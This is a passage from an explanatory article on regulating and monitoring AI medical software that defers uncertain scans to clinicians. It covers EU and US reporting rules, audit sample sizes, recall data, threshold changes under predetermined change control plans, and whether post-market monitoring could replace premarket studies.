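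The definition of a malfunction also gives makers a reason to keep their labelling vague. A maker that promises an answer on 80% of scans has a malfunction to assess when coverage falls to 40%, but one that promises nothing about coverage can argue that the software is working as intended. Regulators could prevent this by requiring makers to state a range for coverage and a maximum time to defer.

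### Whether a rising deferral rate must be reported

The deferral rate is the easiest thing to monitor, because the maker can calculate it without knowing any diagnoses. If a program normally defers 20% of cases, it should defer about 200 of the next 1,000, and the count would usually fall between 175 and 225 if only chance were at work. A count of 260 would almost certainly mean something had changed, such as the scanner, the patients or the software.

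That increase would be statistically significant, but Article 88 might still not require a report. A proper deferral is not an incident, so the maker could argue that more deferrals do not mean more incidents. The counterargument is that a large fall in coverage is a decline in the device's performance, which is an incident. Even then, the maker must report the trend only if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks. A rise from 20% to 26% at a well-staffed hospital probably would not meet that test, but a rise to 60% that left stroke patients waiting probably would.

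Article 88 compares the increase with the frequency the maker foresaw, and the maker's own plan sets the statistical method and observation period in advance. A notified body reviewing the plan should therefore ask for an expected deferral rate with upper and lower limits. A falling rate can be more dangerous than a rising one, because a new scanner may be causing the program to give confident results on cases it used to defer.

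US law has no equivalent of Article 88. But if a manager learns from a trend analysis that a reportable event needs urgent action to protect public health, the five-day reporting limit begins.

### Why wrong answers surface late or never

When a program defers, a clinician looks at the case, often the same day. The maker can record what the program would have answered and compare it with the clinician's decision. When the program answers and nobody reads the case, an error usually surfaces only if the patient gets worse and someone connects this with the earlier result. A patient who goes to a different hospital may never appear in a report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an FDA report about a patient whose heart analysis was negative and who later had serious chest pain and another scan.

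The maker may have a log of each input, confidence score and answer, while the hospital has the records of biopsy results, readmissions and deaths. Calculating selective risk requires linking the two sets of data, which the maker and hospital may have little reason to do. Part 803 requires the maker to ask the hospital about an event once the maker has learned of it, but this doesn't help with errors nobody has noticed.

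The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also shorter than the time it can take to discover a missed diagnosis. The MASAI trial needed about two years to count interval cancers, and patients whom IDx-DR clears wait 12 months for another test. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check these later findings against the AI's original output unless the maker had kept a copy.

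Coleman and Pencina propose a registry shared by hospitals that use the same device. Software inside each hospital's record system would find relevant outcomes and turn them into anonymous summaries for the maker, the other hospitals and the FDA. The summaries could show that a program misses more disease at one hospital than elsewhere. But participation would be voluntary, and the hospitals with the fewest staff to monitor AI might be the least likely to join.

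They would reserve this monitoring for devices whose programming makes their output unpredictable. Devices whose output may shift as they analyse new data would instead be retested with the maker's original tests, at growing intervals if the results stayed stable. Repeating these tests takes little work and would catch a change in the software. But it would miss a problem caused by a change in the patients, because unchanged software would pass the same tests every time.

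### How many answered cases to audit

The most direct check is to have clinicians re-read a random sample of the cases the program answered. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a useful approximation, often called the rule of three:

Highest error rate consistent with a clean audit ≈ 3 ÷ n

An audit of 600 cases with no errors therefore supports an error rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. If the audit finds errors, the limit rises:

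| Errors found in 600 cases | Observed rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% |

A small audit that finds no errors offers little reassurance. The program in the earlier worked example is wrong on 2% of the cases it answers, but an audit of 50 of those cases would find no errors about 36% of the time.

For rare diseases, even 600 cases are too few. If 5 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, an audit of 600 cleared examinations that finds no missed cancers is barely enough to rule out a program that clears everyone. The Córdoba trial's minimum rate was one missed cancer per 1,800 cleared examinations. At that rate, an audit of 600 would find no missed cancers about 72% of the time. If the rate doubled, it would still find none about half the time.

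Screening programmes therefore also need to follow patients through cancer registries. They can audit more of the cases just above the confidence threshold, where errors are probably more common, as long as they also audit a random sample of the rest to look for errors the AI made with high confidence.

These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If auditors catch only half, a clean audit of 600 cases supports a rate below about 1%, not 0.5%. Since clinicians tend to follow AI advice, auditors should read each case before they see the program's answer.

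### What current reports and recalls capture

Researchers have learned little about how AI fails from the FDA's public database of adverse events. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have reported more diligently, and nobody knows how often people used each device, so these counts do not show that the two products were unsafe.

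None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Location was also missing from 90% of reports on other devices, but it matters more for AI, whose accuracy can vary between hospitals. Two reports recorded deaths, and in both the family had indicated that the device was not to blame. Babic and colleagues argue that a program's poor performance in a new population, or its bias against one group, does not fit the FDA's category of "malfunction". Deferring on the wrong patients does not fit that category either.

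*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices and found that makers had recalled 43, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no public warning, either as a matching report in the FDA's database or as a safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. The search may have missed reports filed under other product names.

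Among the recalled devices, the most commonly reported problem was how people used them (12 devices), followed by software problems (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). Many of the recalls may have been unrelated to AI, since makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of stand-alone software.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices. AI devices may be safer, but these low rates are weak evidence of safety for software that works alone, because a wrong answer goes unreported if nobody checks it.

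### Changing the threshold after authorisation

Monitoring may show that the threshold is wrong for some hospitals. The maker then has to work out whether it can change the threshold without going back to a regulator.

For a device with 510(k) clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 applies this to software. It generally expects a new submission if a change could significantly affect clinical performance, but not if it only returns the device to its specifications. The likely results for a threshold are:

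| Change | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital chooses another setting within the authorised range | No submission | No new assessment |
| The maker fixes a bug so that the original threshold applies again | Usually no new 510(k) | Usually no new assessment |
| The maker lowers the threshold everywhere so that the program answers more cases | Probably a new 510(k), unless an authorised plan covers it | Class III: notified body approval if it could affect safety or performance. Classes IIa and IIb: depends on whether the change is substantial |
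| The maker tells hospitals they can stop reading the answered cases | New submission | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

Raising the threshold can also require a new 510(k), because it sends more patients into a queue. A maker that raises it to fix a safety problem may have to notify the FDA even if no new 510(k) is necessary. Makers must report corrections that they make to reduce a risk to health, and the eCFR defines a "correction" to include adjusting a device where it is in use.

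A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get approval for such changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a confidence threshold, it might contain these terms:

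- The maker may set the threshold anywhere between 85% and 95% for each hospital.
- Before each change, clinicians re-read 600 recent cases from that hospital that the program would answer at the new setting, and find no more than six errors. This supports an error rate below 2%.
- Coverage stays above 70%, and the program does no worse for any listed patient group.
- The maker restores the old setting if later audits fail.

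The maker needs to test each change on new cases. Otherwise it could keep trying thresholds on the same 600 cases until one passed by luck. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) also has to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use one to turn a program whose answers a radiologist always reads into one that works alone.

The MDR currently has no PCCP. For class III devices, the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most software in classes IIa and IIb, the maker must tell the notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, so it is less clear whether changing a single threshold must be reported. Older devices may keep their old certificates only if their design does not change significantly, and the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on these devices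 counts a change of algorithm as significant. It is debatable whether a new threshold is a new algorithm, but a notified body could easily decide that it is if the threshold changes which patients a clinician sees.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would let makers agree on change plans with notified bodies. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the maker planned and the first assessment covered is not a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment. That rule will not affect medical devices before August 2028.

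### Whether monitoring could replace some evidence before sale

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which sets no policy, asked how people measure AI devices in real use, what should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. It observed that most evaluation relies on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in the clinic change.

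The replies mostly disagreed about who should do the monitoring. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, told the FDA that the agency's existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms", according to MedTech Dive. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may need no special monitoring. This argument is unconvincing for software that defers to a clinician, because software with a fixed threshold can start deferring the wrong patients when a hospital buys a new scanner.

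The American Hospital Association (AHA) wants device makers to do the monitoring, with stricter requirements for riskier devices, noting that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the AHA also wants adverse event reports to capture problems specific to AI. These requests are reasonable, but makers cannot calculate error rates without hospitals' data on outcomes. The AHA would also exclude decision support software that is not legally a device. This software, which the FDA does not review before sale, would then not be monitored after sale either, and nobody would collect evidence on whether clinicians catch its mistakes.

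Patients pointed to harms that neither system records well. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, asked the FDA to count extra appointments, delayed care and distress. Needless deferrals cause these harms, and very few of them would qualify as serious injuries.

In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" for generative AI devices in return for more monitoring after sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for declining performance. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could set the terms of this monitoring.

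Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that no earlier study would have predicted. This matters for products built on another company's language model, because that company may update the model without involving the device maker. Innolitics has proposed testing such products every night on artificial cases, with another language model as the grader. These tests could catch a sudden change by morning, but they would be less reliable for judging deferrals, since AI judges in Afrasyab's study accepted many replies that physicians rejected.

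The objection to monitoring is that it finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose a program answers 10,000 cases a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and clinicians re-read 100 of them each month. In more than a third of months, the clinicians would find no errors. After six months they would have re-read 600 cases and found about six errors, while the program would have made about 600. A study of 600 suitable cases before sale would have provided the same information without exposing patients to errors.

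Ren and colleagues' results also give some support for studying clinical performance before sale. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of device that are sold without such studies, and the adjusted estimates were too uncertain to be conclusive.

The trade seems reasonable for a program whose mistakes show up quickly and do little lasting harm, such as one that defers too many routine cases. Monitoring would reveal the problem within days, and the maker could change the threshold under a PCCP. The trade is much harder to justify for a program that rules out cancer or stroke without a clinician, because an audit would find its worst errors too late to help the patient. If regulators accepted less evidence for such a program, they would at least need to limit how many patients' cases it could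 decide alone until enough cases had been audited, much as Utah loosens physician review in stages.
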